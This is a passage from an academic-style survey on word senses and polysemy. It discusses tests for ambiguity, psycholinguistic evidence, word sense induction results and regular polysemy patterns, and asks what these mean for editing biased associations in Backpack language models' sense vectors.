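The ellipsis test uses a sentence that states a word once and applies it twice. "At midnight the ship passed the port, and so did the bartender" cannot mean that the ship passed a harbour and the bartender passed the wine, except as a joke. But "Vintage Noval is a port, and so is blended Sandeman" sounds fine, which suggests that one sense covers both vintage and blended port. A similar test attaches two descriptions to one noun. "The newspaper costs 25p and sacked all its staff" is odd because "newspaper" has to mean a copy for the price and the company for the sacking.

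Under the definition test, which goes back to Aristotle, a word has as many senses as it needs definitions. Each definition must cover as many uses as possible while still separating the word from other words. For example, "sweet fortified wine from Portugal" covers both vintage and blended port, so they share a sense. The harbour is a separate sense of "port" because only a definition as general as "thing" would cover it and the wine together.

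All three tests show that "nurse" is vague about gender, as "neighbour" is. "Anna is a nurse and so is Peter" sounds natural, one definition covers both people, and it makes no sense to say that Peter is a nurse but not a nurse. The pronoun bias that most sense edits target therefore lies within a single sense of the word, and no boundary between senses separates the biased predictions from the unbiased ones.

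### How the tests conflict

Geeraerts argued in *Vagueness's puzzles, polysemy's vagaries* (1993) that the line between vagueness and polysemy is unstable, because the tests for telling them apart contradict one another and each can also give inconsistent results.

The truth test and the definition test give different numbers of senses for "dog". The word can mean the species or only its males, so "Lady is a dog, but not a dog" is true if Lady is a female dog, and the word has two senses under the truth test. It has only one under the definition test, because a definition of the species already covers the males.

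A single test can also change its verdict on the same pair of readings when the sentence changes:

- "John hit the wall and so did Fred" is odd if John meant to and Fred did not. It becomes natural if John stumbles into the wall and Fred then imitates him for a laugh.
- "Judy's dissertation is thought provoking and yellowed with age" sounds wrong. With "still thought provoking though yellowed with age", the oddness disappears, although the first half is still about the contents and the second about the paper.
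- A school can catch fire "when celebrating students' graduation" but not "when visiting the museum". Liu (2025), in *Polysemy and Philosophy*, points out that both sentences combine the building with the people in it, so the choice of senses can't explain the difference.

David Tuggy's article in the same 1993 issue of *Cognitive Linguistics* used the verb "paint". As Trott and Bergen retell it, painting a portrait and painting stripes on a road seem to be different senses, because it is odd to say that I'm painting and Ben is too when I'm painting a portrait and he is painting road stripes. But if the speaker mentions trying to get the colour on evenly, "and so does Jane" can naturally refer to Jane's road stripes. Tuggy concluded that ambiguity and vagueness are the two ends of a continuum, with polysemy in the middle.

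The linguist Alan Cruse found a chain of this kind for "like". John can like blondes and racehorses, racehorses and fast cars, cars and elegant clothes, and so on through aftershave and vintage port to marshmallows. Every neighbouring pair sounds normal, but "John likes blondes and marshmallows" does not. The two ends of the chain seem to involve different senses of "like", but the sense doesn't clearly change at any one link.

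### Dictionary-makers who doubt that senses exist

Adam Kilgarriff, a computational linguist who worked on dictionaries, drew a more radical conclusion in *I don't believe in word senses* (1997), whose title is a remark by the lexicographer Sue Atkins. He accepted that the ellipsis test works on easy words such as "pike" (the fish and the weapon), where no test is needed, but he saw three problems with using it on hard ones. Some pairs of uses can't share a sentence for purely grammatical reasons, as with "Mary ate" and "John ate the apple". People also have to understand a sentence before they can judge whether it is odd, so the oddness may come from general reasoning about newspapers and their owners rather than from the word's entry in the mind. Finally, nobody had shown that different people, or the same people given different sentences, reach the same verdicts.

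In Kilgarriff's view, dictionaries don't settle where one word sense ends and another begins, because buyers want a numbered list that can end an argument, and lexicographers write one whether or not the word divides neatly. He compared four dictionaries for learners of English and found that some separated senses that others combined, such as "bean" for the plant and the food, or "charming" describing a cottage and a host.

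Kilgarriff's alternative starts from how modern lexicographers work. They collect many examples of a word from real texts, group similar ones and write a definition for each group. On this view, the examples are the basic facts, and a sense summarizes one group of them. How to group the examples depends on what the groups are for, so senses exist "only relative to a task". A word is ambiguous if its uses fall into two distant groups and vague if the groups are less distinct, but Kilgarriff expected no sharp line between the two.

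Patrick Hanks, who had edited dictionaries for over thirty years, reached a similar view in *Do Word Meanings Exist?* (2000). He argued that a meaning is an event that happens when somebody uses a word. Dictionaries list a word's "meaning potential", a stock of components from which each use activates a few. The components of the financial "bank" include being an institution, occupying a large building, storing things, keeping them safe and dealing in money. "Blood bank" activates storage and safekeeping but not money, while "in a bank doorway" activates the building. Hanks wrote that there is "no single correct answer" to whether these are separate senses, because it depends on one's purpose or taste.

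Some uses of a word also combine two of its supposed senses. "Check" can mean to inspect or to hold back, and a dictionary separates the two. But Hanks found a sentence about European committees with "very little checking power", and these committees could do little of either. A reader who had to choose one sense would lose part of the meaning.

Hanks regards the riverside "bank" and the financial "bank" as two different words that happen to share a spelling. In a random sample of 1,000 uses of the noun, he found none in which both meanings were equally plausible, so the true rate is probably below 0.3%. His scepticism applies to the division of each word into further senses.

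### Evidence that people respond to boundaries

Trott and Bergen observe that a failed test doesn't prove that sense boundaries don't exist, since better tests might find them. They looked for these boundaries in people's reaction times, which depend less on opinions about whether a sentence sounds odd.

Trott and Bergen took 104 words and wrote four sentences for each, two for each of its two main senses. The sentences differed in little more than one word, as in "They liked the marinated lamb" and "They liked the friendly lamb". Students read two sentences with the same word, one after the other, mixed with nonsensical sentences, and pressed a key to show whether each made sense. If the mind stores senses like dictionary entries, switching senses should slow readers down, and nothing else about the two contexts should matter. If meaning is purely continuous, only the distance between the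 contexts should matter. They measured this distance by comparing the vectors that BERT, a 2018 language model, computed for the word in each sentence.

Both the sense boundary and the distance between uses affected readers. In the first experiment, with 180 participants, readers judged the second sentence correctly 89.3% of the time when the sense stayed the same and 79.9% when it changed. Their correct answers took an average of 1,068 milliseconds when the sense stayed the same and 1,159 when it changed. Including the boundary improved predictions of speed and accuracy even after accounting for distance. Greater distance also slowed readers, though it did not affect accuracy. In the second experiment, with 187 participants, it slowed them even between two uses of the same sense. Trott and Bergen conclude that the mind has sense categories that pull uses of the same sense closer together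 and push others apart, within a space that remains continuous.

This is good evidence that sense boundaries are more than a publishers' convention, but weaker evidence that every use of a word belongs to one sense or the other, because the materials leave out the disputed cases. Each word appeared in only two senses, which at least one of two dictionaries listed separately. Trott and Bergen dropped three words, including "magazine" (glossy and sports), because neither dictionary separated the uses, and eight more because people found even their supposedly same-sense uses barely related. BERT also measures distance imperfectly, so some of the boundary's apparent effect could come from differences in context that BERT doesn't capture.

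Before the experiments, they had asked people to rate how related the two uses in each pair were, from 0 for unrelated to 4 for the same meaning:

| Pair of uses | Average rating | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Same sense | 3.53 | 0.45 |
| Different but related senses | 1.76 | 1.11 |
| Unrelated meanings | 0.44 | 0.37 |

The averages are far apart, as one would expect if the categories are real. But the middle row has more than twice the spread of the others, because its examples range from the two uses of "lamb" to the use of "cell" for part of a brain and part of a prison. An editor who had to turn these ratings into a yes or no would have much more trouble with the intermediate ratings than with those at either end.

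People's ratings agreed with one another quite well (a correlation of 0.79), while BERT's distances matched them less closely (0.58). BERT underestimated how related people found two uses of the same sense, and overestimated how related they found unrelated meanings. If this also holds for Backpacks, the contextualization weights will separate senses less sharply than people do, and editing one sense will also affect others that the editor considers clearly distinct.

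### Why automatic methods do no better than one sense per word

A computer could perhaps find the boundaries that linguists dispute. In word sense induction, a program sorts many sentences containing a word into groups that should correspond to the word's senses, without using a dictionary. Mosolova, Candito and Ramisch (2026), in *In the LLM era, Word Sense Induction remains unsolved*, compared such programs with the simplest rule, which puts all uses of a word into one group.

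Earlier tests had favoured words with many senses. Mosolova and colleagues instead drew words at random from SemCor, a collection of English texts in which annotators had marked the WordNet sense of each word. They kept words with only one sense and took about 10,000 uses each of nouns, verbs and adjectives. To score a grouping, they compared, for each use $i$, the group $C_i$ that the program put it in with the set $G_i$ of all uses that have the same WordNet sense:

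$$P = \operatorname{mean}_i \frac{|C_i \cap G_i|}{|C_i|}, \qquad R = \operatorname{mean}_i \frac{|C_i \cap G_i|}{|G_i|}, \qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

$P$ falls when a group mixes senses, and $R$ falls when the program splits a sense over several groups. On the final test set, the scores out of 100 were:

| Method | $F$ |
|---|---|
| PolyLM, the best earlier system | 72.7 |
| Grouping BERT's vectors, with up to 150 extra sentences per word | 74.0 |
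| One group per word | 74.4 |
| Grouping vectors with the help of Wiktionary | 76.0 |

The only method that beat the simple rule of one group per word used Wiktionary to train the vectors, to keep examples of the same sense together and to set the number of groups. Mosolova and colleagues did not test whether its lead of 1.6 points could be due to chance. During development, they also asked language models to sort the examples. GPT-4o scored 66.9 and a 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 64.2, compared with 73.6 for one group per word. Those models date from 2024 and are far weaker than current ones, so the language-model result may no longer hold.

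The simple rule scores higher largely because most words are used mainly in one sense. In an invented example, a word has ten uses, eight in one sense and two in another. Putting all ten together gives $P = 0.68$ and $R = 1$, so $F = 0.81$. A program that correctly isolates the two rare uses but splits the other eight into two groups of four never mixes senses, so $P = 1$. But $R$ drops to 0.6 and $F$ to 0.75, because the program also divides a sense that WordNet treats as one.

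The result doesn't prove that senses are unreal, because a program may lose points for dividing a word sensibly but differently from WordNet. Mosolova and colleagues acknowledge that relying on a single inventory introduces a bias. The pattern across parts of speech also suggests that the programs detect something. For verbs, which have the most senses, the best grouping in development scored 67.8 and the simple rule 65.7. For adjectives, the simple rule led by 80.0 to 77.0.

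When editing a model, treating a word as having one sense is a better default than trusting an automatic division into senses. It is a poor default if the harm occurs in a rare sense, because a method can score well on this test while missing rare senses entirely.

### The argument against sense edits

These findings suggest an argument that sense edits have no proper extent:

1. An edit must cover some uses of a word and leave others alone.
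2. Choosing those uses requires a boundary between the word's senses.
3. Neither the linguists' tests nor people's judgements provide a single boundary.
4. So nothing determines which uses the edit should cover.

The first premise is true only if the model should behave differently in different uses of a word, as when "rock" needs correcting in texts about music but not geology. An editor who wants to balance "he" and "she" after "secretary" wants this whether the word means a typist or a government minister, so the edit is the same wherever one sense ends and the other begins.

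The second premise is the weakest. An editor needs to separate harmful uses from harmless ones, and this division may not follow the senses. With "nurse", both kinds occur within one sense. Kilgarriff's scepticism about word senses helps the editor here. If senses exist only relative to a task, the editor can group a word's uses in whatever way helps remove the harmful association, without finding out how many senses the word really has.

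An editor can also supply examples instead of definitions, as in the fine-tuning method of Hewitt and colleagues. This fits Kilgarriff's account, which treats examples as the basic facts. However, the edit also affects sentences that aren't among the examples, and somebody has to judge whether it should. Two editors can agree on every sentence in the training set and still disagree about a new one. Examples therefore let an editor make a change without drawing a boundary between senses, but whoever evaluates the result still has to decide where that boundary lies.

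Deciding whether a use of a word is harmful can be as hard as deciding which sense it has. In March 2013 *The Economist* put the Italian politicians Silvio Berlusconi and Beppe Grillo on its cover with the caption "Send in the clowns". Geeraerts notes that Grillo had been a professional comedian, so the word fits him almost literally, whereas for Berlusconi it is purely an insult. Suppose someone wants to edit a model so that it stops insulting politicians as clowns but still describes comedians that way. Berlusconi is an easy case, but Grillo is hard to classify because he is both a politician and a comedian, and the caption applies one plural noun to both men.

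The third premise holds for some pairs of uses and fails for others. People may disagree about how to divide a word but still apply a given division consistently. The computer scientist Yorick Wilks makes roughly this reply in *Is Word Sense Disambiguation just one more NLP task?* He says that people with some training can label the same text using different lists of senses, and that Kilgarriff's own figures on annotators are compatible with a very high level of skill. But in the Word-in-Context test, people's answers differ from the dictionaries' on about a fifth of the pairs. So even after the list of senses has been fixed, an editor will find that some uses have no agreed label.

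The conclusion is therefore too strong. Tomatoes are clearly red even though nobody can say exactly where red turns into orange. Similarly, some uses of a word clearly belong to one sense or the other, even if the uses in between are disputed. The argument does show that how far an edit should extend among the disputed uses is undetermined. How much this matters depends on how many of the harmful uses are disputed.

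### Dividing "handbag" in three ways

Kilgarriff examined all 715 uses of "handbag" and its verb forms in the British National Corpus, a large collection of British texts. The dictionary he consulted gives the word a single sense, a small bag in which women carry money and personal things. A couple of dozen uses stretched that definition or fell outside it. He lists 21 of them:

- two names, such as a restaurant called the Drowning Handbag
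- four comparisons and shifts of meaning, such as bats hanging in trees "like handbags"
- five about Margaret Thatcher, who in one of them hits institutions with hers
- six in which a handbag serves as a weapon, mostly for old ladies
- four related to "dance round your handbag", a scornful phrase for groups of women at discos

Suppose a language model has learned the mockery of women in some of these uses, and editors want to remove it. One editor might set a broad target and count all 15 Thatcher, weapon and disco uses as mockery. Another might count only the four disco uses, reasoning that satire of a prime minister is ordinary politics and that a woman who swings her handbag at somebody is just fighting. The table compares three edits, assuming for simplicity that each changes exactly the uses it is meant to cover.

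| Uses the edit covers | Reach, broad target | Other uses changed | Reach, narrow target | Other uses changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 715 (one sense) | 100% | 700 | 100% | 711 |
| The 21 unusual ones (two senses) | 100% | 6 | 100% | 17 |
| The 4 disco ones (finer senses) | 27% | 0 | 100% | 0 |

Coarser divisions keep reach high but lower specificity, and finer ones do the opposite. In the last row, though, the same edit has a reach of 27% or 100%, depending on which uses count as the target. More data would not settle which figure is right, because the two editors agree about what every sentence means. Published scores for reach and specificity are therefore meaningful only alongside a list of the uses the researchers meant to change.

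Most uses of "handbag" are clear, since 694 of the 715 (97%) are not on Kilgarriff's list of unusual ones, but all of the mockery that either editor wants to remove is in the other 3%. Stereotypes about occupations, by contrast, can appear in ordinary uses of a word, such as "the nurse said that". The boundary problem is therefore likely to be mild for the pronoun biases that researchers have mostly studied, and more serious for insults and scorn, which often depend on an extended use of a word.

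### Whether gradual weights suit gradual meanings

A Backpack doesn't have to put each use on one side of a line, because the effect of a sense edit varies with the contextualization weight. This resembles Hanks's picture, in which a word always has the same components and each context activates them to a different degree. As an invented example, suppose an edit to "handbag" subtracts 4 from one sense vector's score for a mocking word:

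| Use | Weight of the sense | Change in the logit | Odds of the mocking word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear mockery | 0.30 | −1.20 | 30% of what they were |
| Borderline | 0.15 | −0.60 | 55% |
| Ordinary bag | 0.02 | −0.08 | 92% |

Here the edit applies fully to the clear cases, at about half strength to the borderline one, and hardly at all to the ordinary ones. Nobody had to decide whether the borderline use belongs to the scornful sense. If harm comes in degrees, as it seems to in the Thatcher examples, a partial correction may be the right response.

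This advantage depends on the weights following the distinction the editor cares about, but they did barely better than guessing on the Word-in-Context test. That test accepts only "same" or "different" as answers, so it may fail to detect weights that track degrees of similarity in meaning. Comparing the weights with graded ratings like those Trott and Bergen collected would be a fairer check. Their reading experiments suggest looking for a gradual change within each sense and an extra jump between senses.

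## Regular polysemy: meanings that vary by the same pattern across many words

"Lamb" can mean an animal or its meat, and so can "chicken", "salmon" and "lobster". Linguists call this regular polysemy. A harmful association might follow such a pattern across many words, but an edit to a sense vector changes only one word.

The linguist Juri Apresjan defined regular polysemy in 1974. *Inheriting polysemy* (2009), a chapter that builds on his paper, describes it as two or more words each having two senses, with the same relationship between the senses of every word. Homonyms don't qualify because their meanings are unrelated, as with the bank of a river and a savings bank. A one-off metaphor has related senses, but other words don't follow the same pattern. For example, "mouse" can mean a device for moving a cursor, but names of other rodents have no such use. Metaphors can be regular if many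 words share them, as when "rat", "pig" and "snake" describe people's characters.

Many linguists also expect speakers to be able to extend a regular pattern to new words. Srinivasan and Rabagliati (2015), in *How concepts and conventions structure the lexicon*, contrast "he ate some seagull", which is acceptable English, with "he bought a plastic", which is hardly acceptable. "Glass" and "tin" each name both a material and an object made of it, but speakers don't freely extend that pattern to new words.

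Some common patterns are:

| Pattern | Words | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Animal and meat | chicken, lamb, lobster | feed the chicken; salt the chicken |
| Container and contents | pot, bottle, bowl | wash the pot; stir the pot |
| Building and institution | school, university | paint the school; the school banned drones |
| Place, government and population | France, Japan | visit France; France signed; France voted |
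| People and language | Japanese, Finnish | the Japanese; speak Japanese |
| Occupation and activity | nurse, guard, tutor | ask the nurse; nurse the patient |

### Extending a pattern to new words

Srinivasan and Rabagliati surveyed 27 English patterns with 29 native speakers of 14 other languages, and checked their own judgements with four English speakers. For almost every pattern, one question used an invented word. For example, participants imagined a newly discovered animal called a "dax" and someone eating its meat, then rated from 1 to 5 how acceptable "The dax is tasty" would be in their language. Ratings varied a lot between patterns, but speakers of different languages largely agreed on which patterns accept new words (the average correlation between languages was 0.57).

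Nearly all the patterns exist outside English, with only 23 of the 390 combinations of pattern and language (6%) missing. The meanings of individual words vary more across languages. For example, the word for glass can name a car window in Spanish and a mirror in Russian. Srinivasan and Rabagliati attribute this to how tightly a pattern fixes the new meaning. Once people know that an animal's name can refer to meat, they know which meat it is, whereas an object made of glass could be a cup, a mirror or a window. The more similar a pattern's readings were across languages, the more readily people extended it (a correlation of 0.91).

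The survey has obvious weaknesses. All the participants spoke English, a single example was enough to count a pattern as present in a language, and the survey looked only for patterns that English has. But the "dax" question is good evidence that speakers do more than memorise a list. Even productive patterns have exceptions. For example, "cow" rarely names a meat in English, probably because "beef" already does.

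*Regular polysemy and novel word-sense identification* reports that the more regular a pattern is, the less people notice the new senses it produces. Someone who reads through text to collect test sentences for an edit may therefore miss these senses.

### How many nouns have related senses

In *A Lexicon for Underspecified Semantic Tagging*, Buitelaar describes CoreLex, a lexicon that groups nouns by their pattern of senses. He reduced the senses in WordNet to 32 broad types, such as animal, food, artifact and communication. The seven WordNet senses of "book" fall into only two of these types, artifact and communication. Nouns with the same combination of types form a class. The class for animal and food has 37 members, including "lamb", "lobster" and "snail".

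Buitelaar counted 1,637 of the 37,793 noun stems in WordNet, or 4.3%, as true homonyms. He described the other 95% as having interpretations that are all somehow related. The 4.3% figure is in the same range as an estimate cited by Trott and Bergen that 7% of English words have unrelated meanings.

Fewer than 95% of nouns take part in a regular pattern, because many have only one broad type. Buitelaar's figures imply that about 62% of noun stems in the Brown corpus, a collection of American texts, have only one. If the share is the same across WordNet, homonyms, whose meanings are unrelated, make up about 11% of the nouns with more than one type, which is higher than their share of all nouns.

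The sorting is also rough. Buitelaar treated a noun as a likely homonym if no other noun had the same combination of types, and he had to remove classes whose nouns shared a combination only by accident. "Drill", "ruff", "solitaire" and "stud" can each name an act, an animal and an artifact, but no pattern links those meanings. WordNet also gives "door", "gate" and "window" different lists of senses, although their meanings vary in much the same way. An editor who relied on a dictionary to find all the words in a pattern would miss some.

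### Three accounts of how people store the readings

On one account, people store each reading of a word separately, and a listener works out which one the speaker chose. Devitt (2021), in *Semantic Polysemy and Psycholinguistics*, defends a view of this kind and argues that the psycholinguistic experiments do not undermine it. The account explains why English speakers use "glass" for a cup but not for a mirror, which they simply have to learn. It less easily explains how people understand "seagull" when it refers to the bird's meat, because few people can have already stored that reading.

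A rule would easily explain the meat reading of "seagull". If people store the animal reading and derive the meat reading from it, they can do the same for an animal they have just heard of. But this account needs something extra to explain exceptions such as "cow".

The remaining option is to give each word a single entry with several aspects. CoreLex does this and marks how the aspects combine. "Book" has the type information•physical, where the closed dot means that a book can be read as both at once in a text. "Lamb" has the type animal∘food, where the open dot means that the two readings are related but do not normally occur together.

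Srinivasan and Rabagliati think that people learn individual readings as conventions but find some relationships between readings easier to grasp than others. They think this is why the same patterns appear in so many languages.

A Backpack could resemble any of these accounts. It might have something like a list, with one sense vector of "lamb" for the animal and another for the meat. The network that produces the sense vectors might have learned something like a rule, turning any animal word into a vector that promotes "roast". Or a single vector might act like a rich entry and promote both "roast" and "farm". Changing only the meat reading would be easy in the first case and hard in the last.

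### Sentences that need two readings at once

In "The newspaper on the table has fired its editor," "newspaper" refers to a printed copy in the first half and a company in the second. The sentence should sound as bad as one that puns on two homonyms if people have to pick one stored reading, but it should sound fine if they have a single entry with both aspects.

Haber and Poesio (2021), in *Patterns of Lexical Ambiguity in Contextualised Language Models*, tested 28 nouns with short sentences such as "The newspaper fired its editor in chief" and "The newspaper got wet from the rain". Some participants rated how similar the noun's meaning was in two sentences. Others saw the two joined into one sentence and rated how acceptable it was. On a scale from 0 to 1, the averages were:

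| Readings of the noun | Similarity | Acceptability when joined |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Different but related | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Unrelated | 0.17 | 0.41 |

Related readings score in between on both measures, so neither prediction is quite right. The acceptability ratings are noisy, with agreement between raters of only 0.34 (1 would be perfect).

Words with the same pattern of meanings did not always get similar ratings. The similarity ratings for the readings of "newspaper" had a correlation of 0.89 with those for "magazine", but the average correlation over all pairs of words that share a pattern was only 0.44. Just 3 of the 24 correlations were statistically significant, partly because each word has so few readings to compare. The animal and meat readings gave consistent results, while words like "beer", which can also mean a glass of beer, showed no common pattern. BERT's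 vectors likewise separated animals from meat well but consistently grouped the uses of words like "beer" wrongly.

Haber and Poesio had to leave out GPT-2 because every test sentence began with the noun. A model that reads from left to right gives "newspaper" the same vector in "The newspaper fired" and "The newspaper got wet", because the words that distinguish the two meanings come later. A Backpack also reads from left to right, but it computes new contextualization weights for every prediction. It could give a company-related vector of "newspaper" a high weight after "has fired its", even if a paper-related one had the higher weight a few words earlier. The architecture therefore allows for sentences that use two readings of a word, but they are a problem for an editor who labels each occurrence with one sense. Labelling each prediction instead would avoid this.

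*LLMs' Understanding of Natural Language Revealed* (2024) reports that chatbots failed on such sentences, for instance by answering that the copy of a newspaper someone had thrown away had fired a columnist. The evidence is a few prompts to models that are now well out of date.

### What reading experiments show

If a word's related meanings share some representation in people's minds, it is more plausible that they also share some in a model trained on human text. Experiments on whether people's minds work this way have produced conflicting results.

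Frazier and Rayner (1990) measured how long people spent reading sentences in which an ambiguous word came before the text that favoured its less common meaning. According to *Processing and Representation of Ambiguous Words in Chinese Reading*, homonyms slowed readers down at that later text compared with control words, but polysemous words did not. Frazier and Rayner concluded that readers commit to one meaning of a homonym immediately, but begin with an unspecific core meaning of a polysemous word and fill in the details later.

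Klein and Murphy (2001) came to the opposite conclusion. Their participants read a phrase such as "daily paper" and then decided whether a second one, such as "shredded paper", made sense. People were slower and less accurate when the sense changed, much as they were with homonyms, which suggests that they store the senses separately. Foraker and Murphy later found more support for separate storage by tracking readers' eye movements.

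The disagreement may come partly from lumping different kinds of polysemy together. Klepousniotou, Titone and Romero (2008) also asked people to judge phrases, but sorted the words by how much their senses overlap, and found weaker competition between senses when the overlap was high. The electrical brain responses recorded in *Metaphor Is Between Metonymy and Homonymy* also suggest that a literal sense and a metonymic one (where a word names something closely associated, such as a container for its contents) may share one representation, while metaphorical senses behave partly like homonyms.

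*The Truth About Chickens and Bats* compares regular and irregular polysemy. Participants had to describe pictures without being ambiguous. They avoided calling either chicken just "chicken" when a live one and a cooked one were both present, but often said "glass" even when a sheet of glass and a drinking glass were both present. The study's explanation is that people noticed a common meaning behind the two chickens, but had stored the two senses of "glass" separately.

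*The Representation of Polysemy* (Pylkkänen, Llinás and Murphy, 2006) used magnetic recordings of brain activity to test whether two senses of a word are merely similar, as two related words are. It found that switching between senses had clearly different effects from similarity alone.

Haber and Poesio (2024) review this literature in *Polysemy* and favour hybrid accounts that combine elements of the older ones. They say that earlier analyses often relied on loose definitions and selective materials, and that related senses range from nearly identical to almost as distant as homonyms. So an editor can't assume that two related readings share a component. In people, animal and meat readings probably share one, but the readings of "glass" probably don't. Sense vectors may differ from people in both cases.

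### Bias in only one reading of a word

If a word is biased in one reading and harmless in another, an edit should ideally change only the first. Zhou, Kaneko and Bollegala (2022), in *Sense Embeddings are also Biased*, built a dataset to measure such differences, the Sense-Sensitive Social Bias dataset. It uses simple templates to contrast three pairs of readings:

| Contrast | Words | Test cases |
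|---|---|---|
| Race and colour | black | 733 |
| Nationality and language | Japanese, Finnish, Arabic and 13 others | 2,304 |
| Noun and verb | nurse, engineer, judge, carpenter, guide, mentor | 324 |

For example, the sentences pair both "black people" and "the black dress" with pleasant and unpleasant adjectives. They describe Japanese people as nice or stupid, and the Japanese language as easy or difficult to understand. For occupations, the sentences vary the pronoun, as in "she used novel material to engineer the bridge".

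Zhou and colleagues first tested LMMS and ARES, two collections with a separate vector for each WordNet sense. They compared these with word vectors that they made by averaging all the senses of a word. Scores further from zero mean more bias:

| Reading | LMMS, average | LMMS, sense | ARES, average | ARES, sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| black (race) | 5.36 | 4.64 | 5.40 | 5.67 |
| black (colour) | 5.36 | 1.64 | 5.40 | 4.83 |
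| Nationality | 7.78 | 7.01 | 6.94 | 5.75 |
| Language | 7.78 | 8.23 | 6.94 | 7.38 |
| Noun | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Verb | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

An average has to give both readings the same score, so it hides the difference between race and colour, which is large in LMMS and small in ARES. Surprisingly, languages score higher than nationalities in both collections. Zhou and colleagues note that the language and nationality readings are much closer to each other than the race and colour readings are.

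They also report that sense vectors can be biased when word vectors are not, but the evidence for this is weaker. On an older test of associations, the sense vectors scored further from zero than the averages in all five categories, although the averages were already clearly biased in nine of the ten comparisons. The method also took the strongest match among all combinations of senses, which gives a word with many senses more chances to show a strong association. On a separate gender test, the averages were more biased than the sense vectors.

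They then tested BERT and SenseBERT, a version of BERT trained to recognise broad WordNet categories. The score is the percentage of sentence pairs in which the model rates the stereotypical sentence as more likely, minus 50. Zero means no preference, and a negative score means a preference for the anti-stereotypical sentences.

| Reading | BERT base | SenseBERT base | BERT large | SenseBERT large |
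|---|---|---|---|---|
| black (race) | 10.19 | 14.81 | −17.59 | 0.00 |
| black (colour) | −6.64 | −2.96 | −8.88 | 9.84 |
| Nationality | 5.79 | 15.34 | 4.28 | 8.10 |
| Language | −0.17 | −2.95 | 6.25 | −3.82 |
| Noun | 10.42 | 14.06 | 3.13 | 3.13 |
| Verb | 12.89 | −3.74 | 0.22 | −15.44 |

The base models partly support the idea that bias can belong to one reading of a word. Both are biased toward the stereotypical sentences for race and nationality but not for colour and language. However, BERT base is biased against the stereotypes for colour (−6.64) slightly more than it is biased toward them for nationality (5.79). The large models do not consistently show this pattern. BERT large is strongly biased against the racial stereotypes, and SenseBERT large is neutral on race but biased on colour.

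The sentences about "nurse" show how hard such a test is to write. The dataset treats "he is a strong nurse" as the stereotypical version because it links praise with men, although the usual stereotype links nurses with women. For the verb, one sentence describes a parent who made milk to nurse a crying baby. SenseBERT prefers "she" there, which counts as bias even though the preference is mostly correct.

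Zhou and colleagues measured bias without trying to remove it, and their models are now several generations old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. The dataset's design is still useful because the harmless reading of each word can serve as a hard negative, a similar case that an edit to the harmful reading should leave unchanged. In a Backpack, "nurse" has the same sense vectors as a noun and as a verb. Balancing the pronouns after "the nurse said" could therefore also make "he" more likely after "to nurse the baby," and none of the Backpack experiments described so far checked for this.

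### Do productive patterns defeat word-by-word edits?

One argument is that editing individual words will always miss some of the words affected by a productive pattern. Speakers can extend the pattern to any suitable word, and harmful associations can follow it, but a sense edit changes only the words an editor has chosen.

The survey supports the claim about speakers, at least for tight patterns such as using an animal's name for its meat. But a Backpack has a finite vocabulary, so an editor can go through all 50,257 tokens and change every one that names, say, a nationality, including those whose harmful use nobody has seen yet. This approach mainly misses words that the tokenizer splits into pieces, such as the name of a new country.

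Only some harmful associations follow a pattern across many words. The link between "nurse" and "she" doesn't, since it concerns the ordinary occupation sense of "nurse", but insults that compare people to animals do. Suppose a model tends to continue a sentence about immigrants with "rats". An editor can lower the score that the sense vectors of "immigrants" give to "rats", but the model may then write "leeches" or "vermin", which fit the same pattern. The edit would also make "rats" less likely where it is meant literally, as in a sentence about immigrants who complain about their landlord. Because this pattern is in the words the model predicts, the editor has to do more than search the vocabulary for words to edit. They also have to list the words to discourage, or find a direction that the insults share.

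Word-by-word editing can therefore be laborious and will miss some rare and new words. It may still work for most words that follow a pattern, particularly as a lexicon like CoreLex can supply much of the list of words to edit.

Edits can also lack specificity when two readings share a sense vector, as with the two places called Georgia. In an invented example, an editor wants to stop a model from calling the people of some country corrupt but still let it say so of the government. The country's name has one vector that promotes "corrupt" in both cases, with a weight of 0.25 in texts about the people and 0.20 in texts about the government. Lowering the vector's score for "corrupt" by 4 cuts the odds of the word to 37% of what they were in texts about the people and 45% in texts about the government, so the edit weakens the informative use of the word nearly as much as the prejudiced one.

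Changing two vectors in opposite directions, as in the earlier example of "rock", would probably work less well here, because texts about a government resemble texts about its people much more than texts about music resemble texts about geology. A shared vector can help, though, when a model produces contemptuous text about both a people and their language, because one edit improves the text about both.

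There is recent evidence that different senses of a word share features in Transformers. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) examined sparse autoencoder features, which are directions in a model's internal activity that a second network finds after training. In GPT-2 and a small Pythia model, 18% to 36% of the active features in a layer did not distinguish between senses of the same word. Using four times as many features for GPT-2 hardly changed the proportion. The study covered ambiguous words in general, and sense vectors might behave differently, but the result suggests that adding components doesn't automatically separate a word's senses.

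### Whether the shared network already contains the patterns

One edit might still reach many words, because the network that produces all the sense vectors may have learned regular patterns as general rules. If it turns the ordinary vectors of "lamb" and "chicken" into sense vectors that promote "roast", it will probably do the same for other words with similar vectors. An editor could then change the rule once instead of editing each animal word separately.

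The existing editing methods don't change the shared network, and fine-tuning avoids changing it so that a change to one word won't spread to others. Changing the network would remove that protection, and the network might connect the wrong words. For example, it might connect "cow" and "lamb" because they have similar uses as animal names, even though only "lamb" regularly names a meat.

An experiment could settle whether the rule exists. Researchers would split single-token animal words into two groups and fine-tune only the shared network to make meat-related words less likely after the first group. They would then measure the change for the second group, with the contextualization weights held fixed. "Cow" and "pig" would serve as hard negatives, along with sentences about live animals. The main comparison would be with a second Backpack that has a free-standing table of sense vectors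 and no shared network. If the edit carries over to the second group only in the model with the shared network, that network contains the pattern.

Researchers could also test an equivalent of the "dax" question in the model. They could add "dax" to the vocabulary and learn its ordinary vector from a few sentences about a living animal, leaving the shared network unchanged. If the resulting sense vectors promote "roast" and "tasty" more than an invented tool's sense vectors do, the model has extended the pattern to a word that never appeared as food in its training.

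The 16 nationality words in the dataset of Zhou and colleagues would be a natural test for harmful associations. An editor could weaken unpleasant descriptions of people for eight of the words and check whether they also weaken for the other eight, using sentences about the languages as hard negatives. Weaker descriptions for the unedited words would mean that an edit can extend to other words with the same pattern of meanings, and unchanged predictions about the languages would mean that it can do so without affecting the language sense.

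## Co-composition: meanings and stereotypes that arise from combinations of words

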